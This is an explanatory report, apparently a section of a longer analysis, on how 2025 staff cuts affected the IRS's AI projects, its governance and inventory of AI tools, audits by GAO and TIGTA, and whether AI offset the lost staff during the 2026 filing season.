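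The staff cuts had begun to affect AI projects by May 2025. An official in the IRS's research and analytics unit said the team could not validate a new AI tool because too few staff were available to collect the audit information. Another official said the agency might not deploy a model for ranking returns, because the program it was meant for might have no one left to do the audits.

Models that learn from past audits are the most vulnerable to the staff cuts. Models that learn from current returns can still produce scores, because taxpayers file new returns every year. But the IRS needs audit results to test those scores, so the cuts make it harder to carry out the checks that TIGTA recommended.

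A smaller workforce also makes random audits harder to justify. In the invented example, suppose the last 10 of the 70 returns the better model picked contain six errors. If the IRS replaced them with 10 random returns, it would expect to find two errors and collect $40,000 less that year, but it would learn about taxpayers the model never selects. An agency under pressure to raise revenue may keep the $40,000 instead, and its models would then rely more and more on returns they had chosen.

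### Why a search for "enforcement" found nothing

Treasury Secretary Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that AI would be used to "enhance collections." FedScoop searched the January 2026 list for "collections" and "enforcement" and found no IRS entries, although GAO counted 43 IRS tools for tax compliance and fraud detection.

The choice of search words alone could produce that result. FedScoop found two fraud-fighting tools in use in the same list, and neither came up in the search. The IRS tends to describe this work with terms such as "compliance", "examination" and "workload selection". Its first public list, in August 2022, named three audit-selection projects: Large Partnership Compliance, Line Anomaly Recommender and Issue Recommender. Neither search word appears in those names or in the Treasury Department's 2023 description of the redesigned research audits.

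Collection is narrower than enforcement. It means obtaining tax that someone already owes, while an audit determines how much they owe. Some of the IRS's collection tools, such as the bots that set up payment plans, may be listed under taxpayer service.

But wording can't explain most of the missing tools. Only 25 of the tools that the IRS could have published in June 2025 appeared individually in January. Even if all 25 were for compliance, at least 18 of the 43 compliance tools must have been absent, unless the agency had since cleared some of its sensitive or research entries for publication. The real number is probably higher, because some of the 25 likely had other purposes.

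The IRS probably withheld many of the missing entries. According to GAO, the agency may mark an entry as sensitive if it reveals how tax enforcement works, and it had marked 55 entries as sensitive. Some secrecy is legitimate, since people who knew exactly what raised a risk score could adjust their returns to avoid it. GAO did not publish a breakdown of the sensitive entries by purpose, so it is unclear how many were audit models. Other entries may be missing because the projects were canceled, and the IRS's internal list itself lacked several tools used in criminal investigations.

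The National Taxpayers Union got the opposite impression from FedScoop's search and wrote that the IRS's AI uses "focus overwhelmingly on enforcement of the tax code." By GAO's count, compliance and fraud tools made up about a third of the total.

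## What did the staff cuts do to the IRS's AI projects?

In 2025 the IRS lost many of the people who built, bought and kept track of its AI, while the Treasury was ordering its bureaus to use more AI. Some projects stopped because of these departures, though nobody has published a full count. Most of the evidence comes from statements IRS officials made to GAO for its March 2026 audit, many of them between May and September 2025.

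| Group | Loss | What AI projects can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics (RAAS) | 63 people who worked on AI | People to build, test and retrain models |
| AI governance team, part of RAAS | Over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors | Help with the rules, and a record of which projects are active |
| Chief Technology Officer's AI team | Half its staff | Technical support for trials |
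| Procurement office | Over 40% of its staff | Someone to buy tools and renew contracts |
| Revenue agents | 33% | Someone to audit the returns a model picks |

The figure for revenue agents is TIGTA's and runs to January 2026. The others are GAO's and cover the first half of 2025.

### The people who built the models

RAAS, the research and analytics unit behind many of the IRS's models, had 620 employees in January 2025. By May it had lost 63 people who supported AI, some of them part-time. Most of the 63 had designed, developed or overseen AI projects, and over a dozen had helped research new methods and tools. They made up about 10 percent of the unit's staff, but that figure is not directly comparable to the 28 percent fall across the whole agency because it excludes any other departures from RAAS. GAO does not give the number of AI workers RAAS had before the cuts, so the share of them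 it lost is unknown.

The IRS stepped up its hiring of data scientists in fall 2024, and those hires were probably still on probation when the agency began dismissing probationary employees in February 2025. Officials told GAO that the dismissed staff included experts with significant AI education and experience. By September 2025 the IRS had rehired some of them, while others had found jobs elsewhere. RAAS moved many of those who returned to cover for other people who had left, so they did not go back to AI work.

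After a model goes into use, staff still have to compare its predictions with real results, retrain it when tax law changes and repair it when a connected system changes. If nobody does this, the model may keep running while its results get worse, which is harder to notice than a breakdown.

The IRS also lost people who decided where AI was worth trying. It put its IT unit's chief of AI on administrative leave in March 2025, and three RAAS directors who were heavily involved in AI had resigned by May.

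### Ten of eleven projects lost their support

The Chief Technology Officer's AI team tested tools that the rest of the IRS might adopt, such as software that writes code. In January 2025, the team supported 11 use cases. By May, half of its staff had left, and the IRS had not renewed two contracts that supplied extra workers. The Chief Technology Officer then paused or suspended support for 10 of the 11 use cases. By February 2026, the IRS had disbanded the team and spread its resources across the IT division.

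This is the clearest evidence that the cuts stopped AI work, because the IRS gave limited resources as the reason. It doesn't prove that all 10 projects ended, since other units may have continued some of them without the team's help.

### Is the project still running?

Employees across the IRS left at short notice, and officials told GAO that the remaining staff could have trouble finding out whether an AI project was active, paused or canceled. A project whose status is unknown has nobody to request funding, answer questions about its contract or decide to shut it down.

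The AI governance team would normally resolve this, because it maintains the internal inventory and helps project teams follow the rules. After losing most of its staff, it accepted incomplete inventory entries. It also had trouble keeping up with the "Enterprise AI Front Door", an internal website where employees propose new uses and the team checks whether an existing tool would meet the need.

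The number of stopped projects is uncertain. GAO warned that the June 2025 counts of paused and retired projects might be too low.

Other projects may work but have no one to act on their results. The model for ranking returns, for example, was part of an audit program that was short of staff.

### Contracts that need constant defending

The IRS had 126 AI uses in June 2025, and about 80 percent of them depended on contracts. It had bought 25 as off-the-shelf products, developed 66 with contractors, and developed 10 with both contractors and its own staff. When such a contract expires, the IRS may lose the software license or the people who maintain the tool, even if it wants to keep using the tool.

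The procurement office lost over 40 percent of its staff between May and June 2025. Its officials told GAO that this could cause significant delays in signing, changing and renewing contracts, including some for mission-critical programs.

Between February and June 2025, the Treasury and DOGE repeatedly asked officials to justify individual contracts, and the questions changed from one request to the next. RAAS officials struggled to answer some of the questions because the procurement staff who best knew the technical details had left.

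In May 2025 the Treasury began requiring Secretary-level approval for all new contract awards, purchase orders and other spending commitments. RAAS and IT officials said this made it uncertain whether they could keep developing and deploying AI. For example, they had to justify the licenses for a platform that supports an IRS data warehouse and several AI tools. The IRS renewed that contract for only six months at a time, and RAAS has to justify it again at each renewal.

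Short contracts also make it hard to plan staffing. According to FedScoop's report on a separate GAO audit, IRS officials could not decide how many people they needed to process returns in 2026, partly because the agency had only a temporary contract for scanning paper. They still had no target in January 2026, four months after the agency awarded a longer contract, so the temporary contract can't have been the only problem.

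The IRS canceled some AI contracts, including one for a language translation tool. The officials responsible for the tool said nobody had consulted them. Its users told GAO that it had advantages over the IRS's other translation tool, including a glossary of tax terms that they could improve. The other tool had some technical advantages, but IT staff had been adding those features to the canceled one.

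Cancellations extended well beyond AI. By March 2026 the IRS had ended 167 contracts funded by the Inflation Reduction Act, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot* of spending under that law. The IRS had already paid $784 million on them. *Inflation Reduction Act funds dwindling, but IRS still has billions for tech* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the cancellations reduced the IRS's commitments by $127 million. Neither source gives the number of cancelled contracts that involved AI.

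### The case for buying commercial AI

Another Treasury policy from May 2025 promotes commercial products and requires officials to justify in writing any request to buy something else. The Treasury's chief information officer gave GAO two reasons for wanting the IRS to use more commercial AI: the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, has already certified that some products meet security requirements, and using those products would cost less than developing custom models or paying a contractor to develop them.

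RAAS officials partly agreed, saying certain commercial tools could be sensible if the IRS had suitable controls. The policy is also attractive to an agency that has lost developers. It makes most sense for common office tasks such as summarizing meetings, and probably helps less with audit selection, where a model has to work with the IRS's confidential records.

The IRS also needs staff to buy commercial products, connect them to its systems and check their output. The federal certification covers information security, not whether a product translates tax terms correctly or gives taxpayers the right answers.

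### Several tools for the same job

Some of the IRS's AI work was duplicated before the cuts, which supports the chief information officer's wish to consolidate it. GAO found three examples in the June 2025 inventory:

- **Reading paper forms:** At least six use cases extracted data from scanned tax forms. Five different business units were responsible for them, and the tools came from different vendors. The IRS had retired two by August 2025.
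- **Modernizing old code:** Two similar tools from different vendors helped programmers replace outdated software. The IRS had retired both by September 2025.
- **Finding issues to audit:** Two business units each had a tool that analyzed the same tax form and suggested what to examine.

In the audit example, the small business division started work on its tool before the IRS had an AI inventory to check. The division's officials said that if they had known about the other unit's tool sooner, they might have built on it and saved time and money.

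GAO acknowledges that some overlap can be justified. For instance, testing two products side by side may be a reasonable way to choose one. But the IRS had no procedure for deciding when overlap was worthwhile. Each business unit approved its own projects, and even the IRS's 2024 central reviews did not check whether a similar tool already existed. The IRS suspended those reviews in March 2025. Its February 2026 policy restored central review for high-impact AI but did not add a check for duplication.

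The staff cuts weakened the team best placed to prevent more of these duplicates, though they did not create the existing ones. The new leadership could also have caused some duplication. The Treasury's chief information officer wanted to bring in another commercial AI tool for old code but had not asked the AI governance team whether the IRS already had something similar.

The retirements resulted from a wider pause in IT modernization. In May 2025, the chief information officer told GAO that the IRS had stopped all its modernization projects to reassess them. Before that, the agency had been moving AI models from scattered local systems to shared cloud platforms, which would have made them easier to manage. GAO later urged the IRS to consider what it could reuse from 23 earlier modernization programs, FedScoop reported.

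### How much money is left?

The IRS considered AI a key part of the modernization it planned to fund with its Inflation Reduction Act money, which it can spend until September 2031. Congress has since taken back or blocked about two-thirds of that money, according to GAO.

| Date | Change | Amount left, before spending |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Original funding | $79.4 billion |
| June 2023 | $1.4 billion taken back | $78.0 billion |
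| March 2024 | $20.2 billion taken back | $57.8 billion |
| September 2024 | $20.2 billion blocked | $37.6 billion |
| February 2026 | $11.7 billion taken back | $25.9 billion |

Most of the reduction therefore came before the staff cuts. Bracken reports that by March 31, 2026, the IRS had spent $16.5 billion and had about $9.5 billion left. Of that, $8.6 billion was for technology and operations support, which also covers non-technology costs. TIGTA published these figures in September, and they appear to be the latest available as of early December 2026.

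The money may run out well before the deadline. In April the IRS expected to spend the last of it in fiscal year 2028, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). The agency spent about $0.8 billion between September 2025 and March 2026. At that rate the remainder would last almost six years, so the IRS must expect to spend much faster.

Much of the money from the Act has gone to running costs. The IRS told TIGTA that its annual budget did not cover normal operating expenses. The Tax Adviser, a magazine for tax professionals, reported that the agency had used $3.5 billion from the Act for labor and $1.3 billion to operate and maintain existing IT. The IRS's $12.3 billion annual budget included nothing for modernizing business systems. Bloomberg Government's commentary *Chronic IRS Underfunding Makes Modernization Nearly Impossible* compared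 TIGTA's figures with those in a March 2025 report. Total spending on modernization had risen only from $2.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while spending on labor and contractors had grown by more than $1 billion.

### What the AI itself costs

AI accounts for a small part of this spending. The IRS estimated that RAAS and the IT unit together spent over $58 million on AI in fiscal year 2024. The later estimates, $28 million for 2025 and $32 million for 2026, cover only RAAS because the IT unit did not provide new ones, so they don't show that spending fell by half. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* attributes the whole $58 million to RAAS, which makes spending appear to have halved.

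The IRS told GAO that staff costs could add 30 to 50 percent to these estimates, which would bring the 2024 total to between $75 million and $87 million. Even the higher figure is about 1 percent of the $8.6 billion left for technology and operations. The loss of staff and the new obstacles to contracts probably did more to stop AI projects in 2025 than a shortage of money did. Funding could matter more over a longer period, because AI tools depend on data systems that modernization funds pay for.

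### No plan to replace the lost skills

The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to obtain them. RAAS staff had discussed the problem informally but had not held formal talks with the human resources office. Officials told GAO that they had been busy adapting to the reorganization. The official responsible for workforce planning said that the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. The Treasury had meant to complete its plan by September 2025 but had not made its goals public by that December.

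The hiring freeze made the gap harder to close. OMB's April 2025 memorandum strongly encourages agencies to recruit and keep people with technical AI experience, but the freeze stopped the IRS from using a special authority that had helped it hire data scientists. The agency's short-term hiring plans focused on customer support and audits. They included some computer engineers, some computer scientists and one data scientist, but none specifically for AI.

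RAAS officials expected to struggle to hire even without a freeze, because of how the IRS had dismissed previous staff and because it now required employees to work in the office. AI governance officials said they would have to rely on training existing staff. GAO judged that training could close only part of the gap.

GAO concluded that the staff losses, the plans for more AI and the lack of a workforce plan together raised the risk that the IRS's AI efforts would fail. It based this warning largely on the affected offices' own accounts. The two House Democrats who had requested the audit went further, saying the administration had undermined innovation and accountability by "hollowing out the very experts" who build and oversee these tools, according to The Washington Times (2026).

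Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, replied to GAO on February 25, 2026, that the agency's uses of AI were "growing rapidly". The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. It said RAAS would lead efforts to identify skills gaps and close them through hiring and targeted training, and was also developing AI training for the whole workforce. To reduce duplication, the IRS promised to share more information about existing tools and look for overlap before teams start new ones. It gave no dates or hiring numbers.

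There is little public evidence of progress since then. GAO listed all eight recommendations as open on its web page and expected an update from the IRS in fall 2026, but no update appears to be public as of early December. In a separate audit, GAO recommended that the IRS update its agency-wide workforce plan, and the IRS neither agreed nor disagreed.

Most of the hiring the IRS has announced is for work other than its AI projects. It obtained special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly because it feared shortages in the 2026 filing season, according to an internal memo described by Latin Times. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed adding 1,132 employees to maintain customer service and cutting 4,875 jobs elsewhere, Government Executive reported. The IRS also wrote in the request that it could not sustain its performance with fewer staff unless it modernized. Danny Werfel,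 the former commissioner, urged the agency to publish a detailed plan showing how, when and at what cost technology would make up for the lost workers.

The IRS can still start AI projects with its current staff and contractors, as it did with the pilot for fraud cases that Bracken reported in November 2026.

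## Who checks the IRS's AI, and what have they found?

The IRS reviews its own AI, and GAO and TIGTA audit the agency from outside. For eleven months in 2025 and early 2026, the IRS had no central review of its AI, while it was losing staff and the Treasury was pressing its bureaus to use more AI. Both watchdogs have since found gaps in the records that any reviewer would need.

### Three policies in two years

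The IRS adopted its first AI governance policy in May 2024. In *Interim Guidance for New IRM 10.24.1, Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Principles*, Johnson (2024), then the agency's chief data and analytics officer, gave the final decision on AI to a board of experts from across the agency. The board had to approve any AI that could affect people's rights or safety before a system containing it could go into operation. According to GAO, a second group, the AI Assurance Team, examined every use case and advised whether it was ready.

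That November, TIGTA urged the IRS to set up this structure faster. It also wanted the agency to search its internet traffic logs for visits to outside AI sites and block more of those sites, so that employees would not reveal sensitive information.

Four months later the IRS suspended the structure. President Trump had revoked the Biden executive order behind much of the 2024 policy and told OMB to rewrite its rules. *Interim Policy for AI Governance* (Rashidi, 2025), by the acting chief data and analytics officer, removed the board and the Assurance Team from the process on March 11, 2025, while the IRS waited for the new rules. A business unit could now put AI into operation with approval from its own official or governing body. Project teams still had to list their AI and document their models and data. Rashidi warned that riskier tools launched in this period might face a review later.

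OMB issued its new rules about three weeks afterward, but the IRS did not replace the interim policy until February 10, 2026.

| | May 2024 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who clears AI for operation | Central reviewers, with board approval for AI affecting rights or safety | The business unit | The business unit, after expert review if the AI is high-impact |
| Special safeguards for risky AI | 14 | None | 7 |
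| Notice to people the AI has harmed | Required | Not required | Not on the list |

The change is smaller than the drop from 14 safeguards to seven suggests, because some of the old ones were merged into broader new ones. Independent evaluation, for example, is now part of the impact assessment. But the new list has no separate requirement to check for fairness, monitor for discrimination or tell people when AI has harmed them.

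Under the IRS's February 2026 policy, the official responsible for a tool decides whether it is high-impact. If it is, the revived Assurance Team must check the safeguards before the official accepts the remaining risk. If the official decides that a tool in a category presumed to be high-impact is not, the team gives a second opinion and the board makes the final decision. The Treasury's chief AI officer must renew any waiver every year.

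This process depends heavily on the official's first judgment. An official who decides that a tool matches none of the presumed kinds does not have to justify that decision to the Assurance Team. The same official is responsible for the tool's results, which gives them a reason to avoid extra work and delay. The Treasury Department says its AI Governance Board can reclassify a tool, but the board needs an accurate description of the tool to do so.

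### What was wrong with the inventory

GAO tested the IRS's internal inventory of June 2025 and found at least one flaw in 62 entries. That equals about half of the active uses, or about two-fifths of all entries if the total includes retired and paused projects. The main flaws were:

- **No stated benefit:** Over 25 percent of the use cases did not explain how the AI was expected to help the agency.
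- **No status:** Nearly 10 percent did not show whether the project was active or what stage it had reached. Two of those were already in operation but had no start date.
- **Missing business units:** At least 10 percent left out a unit that was involved, often RAAS or IT.

Some descriptions of benefits were missing because of the form's design. OMB's 2024 version asked for a tool's purpose and benefits in a single field, so a project team could describe one and forget the other. OMB has since split the field, and IRS officials expected the change to solve the problem.

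A missing status or a wrong date does more harm, because reviewers can't tell whether a tool is already affecting taxpayers. In fall 2024, the IRS was using the deployment dates in its inventory to decide which tools to review before an OMB deadline. GAO noticed that some dates were wrong, and the IRS corrected them in time to review the right tools first.

In 2024 the governance team started reviewing every entry for quality, often meeting the project team to understand what a tool did. It stopped these reviews in early 2025 because it had lost so many people. By May it was accepting entries that gave only a tool's name, its business unit and a contact. Officials argued that a partial entry was better than none, since they would at least know that the AI existed.

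GAO suggested that the IRS require the key fields when a team first submits an entry. This would take little staff time, but officials worried that it could discourage busy teams from submitting anything. The IRS could reduce that risk by requiring only a few fields at first, such as status and start date.

### When is one tool two use cases?

GAO and the IRS disagreed about how to count two of the entries. The first covered the research audit model, which two other business units also use to pick returns by risk. IRS officials considered this a single use case because the three uses have a similar goal. GAO wanted three entries so that the IRS would record when each use began, its particular risks and benefits, and whether it was high-impact.

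The second entry combined two tools for programmers, one that translates code between programming languages and a chatbot that answers questions about the code. The governance team argued that programmers use both in the same work, and that the IRS's definition allows several models in one use case. GAO replied that the definition also calls for one specific business use. The project team had confirmed that the two tools run independently.

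GAO has the stronger case on the audit model. A weakness that slightly distorts a research sample could send auditors to the wrong people year after year if the IRS also uses the model to find suspects. The case is less clear for the two programmers' tools, because neither deals directly with taxpayers and separate entries would mean more paperwork for a team that already could not keep up.

The IRS has not applied its own reasoning consistently. It listed its 13 taxpayer bots separately because they cover different tax topics, even though the bots are more alike than a code translator and a chatbot. Under GAO's method, the two disputed entries would have become five.

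### AI that the IRS had not listed

Other AI was missing from the inventory, including ID.me's identity checks, which the IRS added only after GAO raised the matter. Officials told GAO they had not known the company used AI in its service.

The criminal investigation unit had several AI tools from contractors that gather information online to help build criminal cases. None was in the inventory in June 2025. Officials in the unit said OMB's 2024 instructions had not made clear whether commercial tools counted. They found the 2025 instructions clearer and planned to submit seven more use cases. They also said they might have left some out to avoid revealing investigative methods to people outside law enforcement.

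That is a good reason to keep details off a public list, but it does not justify hiding a tool from the IRS's own reviewers. OMB presumes that several kinds of law enforcement AI are high-impact, including tools that identify suspects or monitor social media. If a tool is not in the inventory, nobody outside the unit can check whether it belongs in one of those categories. GAO suggested a brief, general entry in the main inventory and a separate, detailed list for sensitive tools. Similarly, the IRS policy of February 2026 lets a unit keep especially sensitive uses in its own database, as long as it reports how many there are and opens the database to oversight.

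The IRS probably has more unlisted AI, because it had not searched its existing contracts. In May 2025 it still had thousands of contracting documents to examine. Procurement officials said a keyword search would miss some AI, since contracts tend to describe the results the IRS wants rather than the technology. But an official who had tried such a search thought it would work. The IRS had also begun using contract management software with an AI feature that can search the full text of contracts. The software was in the AI inventory, but the procurement office had no plans to use it to look for other AI.

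The IRS should find less unexpected AI in new contracts, because project teams must now get enough information from vendors to complete an inventory entry and have vendors notify them before adding AI features. However, teams should not list AI that a contractor chooses to use if the IRS neither directed its use nor needed it to meet its requirements. That exception may be hard to apply when a contract specifies only a result, because the contractor then chooses the technology. A business unit could easily classify the AI as the contractor's choice and leave it out of the inventory.

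### GAO's eight recommendations

In March 2026, GAO recommended that the IRS:

1. Identify the AI skills it needs and plan how to fill the gaps.
2. Check inventory entries for quality and completeness.
3. Improve the instructions for people who write and review entries.
4. Make clear to staff that the inventory covers AI from contractors and sensitive law enforcement AI.
5. Find its existing contracts that involve AI and inform the people responsible for them of the rules.
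6. Coordinate between business units to avoid unnecessary duplicates.
7. Require each project team to report which agency goals its AI supports.
8. Measure what each use of AI achieves.

GAO says all eight recommendations are still open, although the IRS has partly addressed the fourth. In that one, GAO originally asked for clearer policies and communication, but it dropped the policy part after the IRS covered contractors' AI and sensitive uses in its new policy.

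The eighth recommendation is the most relevant to the staff cuts. The IRS had required project teams to report how well their models performed technically, but not what the AI contributed to the agency's work. GAO said the IRS could measure, for example, the staff time saved by replacing a manual process. Without such figures, the agency can't show which tools have reduced its need for employees, or by how much. IRS officials noted that OMB requires agencies to assess the effects only of high-impact AI, but conceded that other AI might also affect productivity or the help taxpayers get.

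### TIGTA's audit of September 2026

TIGTA looked more closely at the safeguards for high-impact AI in report 2026208059, published on September 28, 2026. Bracken reported that TIGTA's auditors interviewed IRS program managers and data scientists and compared the documentation for five use cases. One had documents describing how the IRS had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documentation.

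Managers in RAAS told the auditors they had carried out the checks and considered whether the data were suitable. They acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made it a priority. TIGTA warned that without written procedures, poor data could lead to "inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs".

Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is across the agency, and a missing document does not prove that the IRS skipped a test. But the Assurance Team has to confirm that the safeguards are in place, and it can't do that for a test without a written record. Losing experienced staff makes this worse, because the person who remembers how a check was done may have left.

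TIGTA recommended that the IRS adopt standard procedures for judging data and record the results. The IRS agreed and said it had already done so.

The audit also found shortcomings in how the IRS applied OMB's required safeguards to high-impact AI. In response, the IRS promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using. OMB's deadline for those assessments had been April 3, and the Treasury had not expected to need any waivers. The later date suggests that the IRS kept some high-impact tools running for months without a required safeguard. Cohn also reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI.

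November has passed, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the IRS finished the assessments.

### Which tools get the high-impact label?

These safeguards apply only to AI that an agency labels high-impact, so how much checking a tool receives depends on the "principal basis" test. Valerie Wirtschafter and Sorelle Friedler objected to the test's wording, and Friedler also told FedScoop that it might confuse some officials and offer a loophole to others who don't want their systems covered.

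The test is difficult to apply to cases like the AI model for large partnerships. Employees reviewed 150 of the returns the model had identified and rejected almost half, so an official could argue that the model was not the principal basis for any of the audits. But the model had already set aside more than 99 percent of the partnerships, and employees had no similar chance to correct its mistakes among those.

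The narrow test has some merit. If every tool that played any part in a decision counted as high-impact, the IRS's depleted governance team would have to review far more AI and might spend less time on the tools that could do the most damage. Under the IRS policy, which follows the narrow test, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself.

The two identity theft tools that act without a person's review, one of which pauses refunds, should be easier to classify, because it would be hard to deny that AI is the principal basis for their actions. An official could still conclude that a short pause has no significant effect, though it could matter to a family waiting for its refund. GAO does not report either tool's designation.

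Little is public about how the Treasury has applied the "high-impact" label. FedScoop found it on only one of at least 16 IT-related IRS entries in the January list. That entry is probably the tool for checking cloud computing code, which the Treasury labeled high-impact. There appears to be no public account of a Treasury entry losing the label when several agencies revised their lists around April.

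Across the government, agencies labeled roughly 430 entries in the 2025 list as high-impact, while roughly 340 entries in the 2024 list had the older labels for AI affecting rights or safety. The labeled share fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent because the whole list grew faster than the number of labeled entries.

### What the National Taxpayers Union wants

The National Taxpayers Union called the Treasury's inventory an example for other governments to follow. It also welcomed the spreadsheet of IRS uses that GAO published, which gives the public details of individual tools. Above all, it argued that AI should never take enforcement action that nobody can review. It wanted a person to review every case before the government imposes a tax, penalty or fine or takes legal action. It also called for staff training, strong oversight and a way to appeal.

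Most of the IRS's audit tools already leave the decision to an employee. The refund tool is a harder case because it delays money before anyone has looked at the return. Requiring an employee to review a return before delaying its refund would protect honest taxpayers from mistaken delays, but the IRS might send money to identity thieves while their returns waited for review. A strict time limit for reviewing returns after their refunds are delayed might be a better safeguard.

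The group also proposed that the Treasury regularly republish the inventory or show its full edit history. The law already requires a new list each year, so the edit history would be more useful. It would let the public see when an agency removed a high-impact label or withdrew an entry, and agencies could provide it at little cost. The group also asked for a clearer explanation of how the Treasury decides what is high-impact.

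### What can a taxpayer do about an AI error?

A taxpayer has the same basic rights whether a mistake came from AI or from an employee. The Taxpayer Bill of Rights includes the right to challenge the IRS's position and be heard, and the right to appeal in an independent forum. Under the IRS policy, the agency's use of AI must not violate these rights. How much they help depends on the kind of error:

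- **A mistaken audit:** The taxpayer generally can't challenge being selected, but can dispute the result with the IRS Independent Office of Appeals. If the IRS formally proposes more tax, the taxpayer usually has 90 days to take the case to the US Tax Court without paying first.
- **A delayed refund:** An employee is supposed to review the case after the AI pauses the refund. The taxpayer can respond to the IRS's letters and, if the delay causes financial hardship, ask the Taxpayer Advocate Service for help.
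- **A wrong answer from a bot:** This is the hardest error to put right, because the answer is not a formal decision that the taxpayer can appeal. The safest course is to check it with an employee or in the IRS's published guidance before filing.

For high-impact AI, the IRS must also offer consistent remedies or appeals. But a taxpayer may never find out that AI was involved, and then would not know to ask for a review. The 2024 policy's safeguards included notifying people negatively affected by the AI and letting people opt out, but the seven safeguards that replaced them include neither.

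The IRS may also delete the records before a dispute ends. It keeps logs of AI prompts for one year, and test logs only until newer ones replace them. It keeps documentation of each use case for three years after it retires the AI, so a taxpayer's lawyer might still learn how a model was meant to work, but not what someone asked it about a particular case.

The policy has stricter rules for generative AI. IRS employees must check its output before using it in government business, and they may not use it to make binding decisions about taxpayers' rights without proper oversight. These rules are in the generative AI part of the policy, so they may not cover older kinds of models, such as those that score returns or flag refunds.

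Live chat with IRS employees also carries risks. In an audit of the service, TIGTA found that 24 employees, 60 percent of those it examined, had handled several chats at once. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* reports that the auditors thought this could worsen service and lead employees to disclose taxpayers' information by mistake. Managers and employees had different ideas about whether the practice was allowed. Until June 2025, managers in the collection unit treated live chat as a pilot, so their reviews of employees' chats did not count toward performance appraisals. They planned to start counting the reviews in April 2026.

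## Has AI made up for the lost staff?

AI has taken over some of the work of the people who left the IRS, but nobody has shown that it does most of that work. In the 2026 filing season, the agency processed about as many returns as the year before with 27 percent fewer people, but its employees answered a fifth fewer calls. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because the IRS also used contractors, moved staff between jobs and lowered its target for answering the phone.

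### What Bessent and Bisignano claimed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Appropriations Committee in May 2025 that the IRS could "enhance collections" through "smarter IT, through this AI boom", according to TechRadar's *IRS could use AI to replace workers after mass layoffs*. The hearing was on a budget that proposed further cuts. He expected collections to "continue to be very robust as they were this year". TechRadar noted that he did not explain how the agency would use AI.

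Bessent's prediction is narrower than a promise that AI would replace the lost workers. It concerns how much tax the IRS would collect, not how quickly it would answer the phone. He also included "smarter IT", so ordinary software counts toward the prediction. "Collections" could mean all the tax the IRS receives or only what it recovers by pursuing people who have not paid.

Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive since October 2025, told a Senate Finance Committee hearing in April 2026 that technology had made up for the staff cuts, according to FedScoop's *IRS chief tells receptive Republicans, doubting Democrats* (2026). In his written testimony, he promised a "digital-first agency" that would also improve collections (Bisignano, 2026). By October he was promoting an "AI-first IRS", which Heckman described as a way to get more out of the agency's workforce.

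The main result Bisignano has cited is the 2026 filing season. He has also said that refunds were "faster" and "larger" than ever, according to Fox Business' *IRS CEO addresses staffing concerns*. The average refund rose 11 percent, to $3,275, but that is not evidence of productivity. An IRS spokesperson linked the increase to new tax cuts in a statement to Rogelberg.

### Two filing seasons compared

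The 2025 tax season is a reasonable baseline from before the staff cuts took full effect. Employees working on it could not take a buyout until after the filing deadline, according to ABC News' *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff*. Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts* reports that TIGTA found no significant effect on that season from the early cuts.

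But 2025 was also an unusually easy year for the IRS. It had its largest workforce in many years and no major tax law changes to put in place, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026). In 2026 it had to handle more than 100 changes to the tax code and begin phasing out paper refund checks. Some of the decline in service would probably have happened even without the staff cuts.

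Most of the figures below come from the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Fiscal Year 2027 Objectives Report to Congress* (2026). The figures for paper returns and pending letters come from GAO, as reported by Thomson Reuters and by Johnson (2026) in *IRS Processing of Paper Returns Took Twice as Long*.

| Measure | 2025 season | 2026 season | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual returns processed | 138.1 million | 138.6 million | National Taxpayer Advocate |
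| Average time to process a paper individual return | 16 days | 30 days | Thomson Reuters |
| Calls received on all lines | 50.2 million | 48.1 million | National Taxpayer Advocate |
| Calls that an employee answered | 12.4 million | 9.9 million | National Taxpayer Advocate |
| Average wait on all lines | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | National Taxpayer Advocate |
| Items awaiting manual work at the end of the season | 9.0 million | 10.5 million | National Taxpayer Advocate |
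| Pending letters from taxpayers | 7.6 million | 6.8 million | Johnson |
| Hours of in-person help | 440,900 | 271,400 | National Taxpayer Advocate |

The IRS did best at processing returns. National Taxpayer Advocate Erin Collins mostly credited the agency's steady progress in information technology. But most of that technology is not AI and was in place before the cuts. Taxpayers filed about 97 percent of individual returns electronically in 2025 and 98 percent in 2026, and ordinary software processes most of those without an employee.

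Paper returns, which need more human work, took almost twice as long to process. Processing times had been falling before the cuts, from 20 days in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026). The IRS's goal is 13 days.

GAO found that employees answered about 2 million fewer phone calls than in 2025, while automation answered only about 300,000 more. By this rough measure, automation made up for about 15 percent of the drop in calls answered by employees.

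A fall in demand helped more than AI did. The IRS received about 28 million calls, by GAO's count, 3 million fewer than the year before. As a result, the share of calls that an employee or a machine answered fell only slightly, from roughly 43 percent to 42 percent. Some of the people who didn't call may have found what they needed online, and others may have given up.

### How the phone measure can rise while more callers get no help

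For years the IRS judged its phone service by a measure called Level of Service. It is meant to show how many of the people who want to speak to an employee manage to do so. In simplified form:

Level of Service = calls answered ÷ (calls answered + callers who hang up in the queue)

The full formula also counts some recorded messages as answers and includes busy signals and disconnected calls in the denominator. It leaves out anyone who hangs up before joining the queue, so a frustrated caller who hangs up on a voicebot at that stage does not lower the score.

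In this made-up example, 100 people call each year. In the second year, the IRS sends more of them to a voicebot first.

| What happens to 100 callers | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an employee | 40 | 32 |
| Hang up in the queue | 20 | 8 |
| Get an answer from the voicebot | 25 | 25 |
| Hang up on the voicebot | 15 | 35 |
| Level of Service | 67% | 80% |
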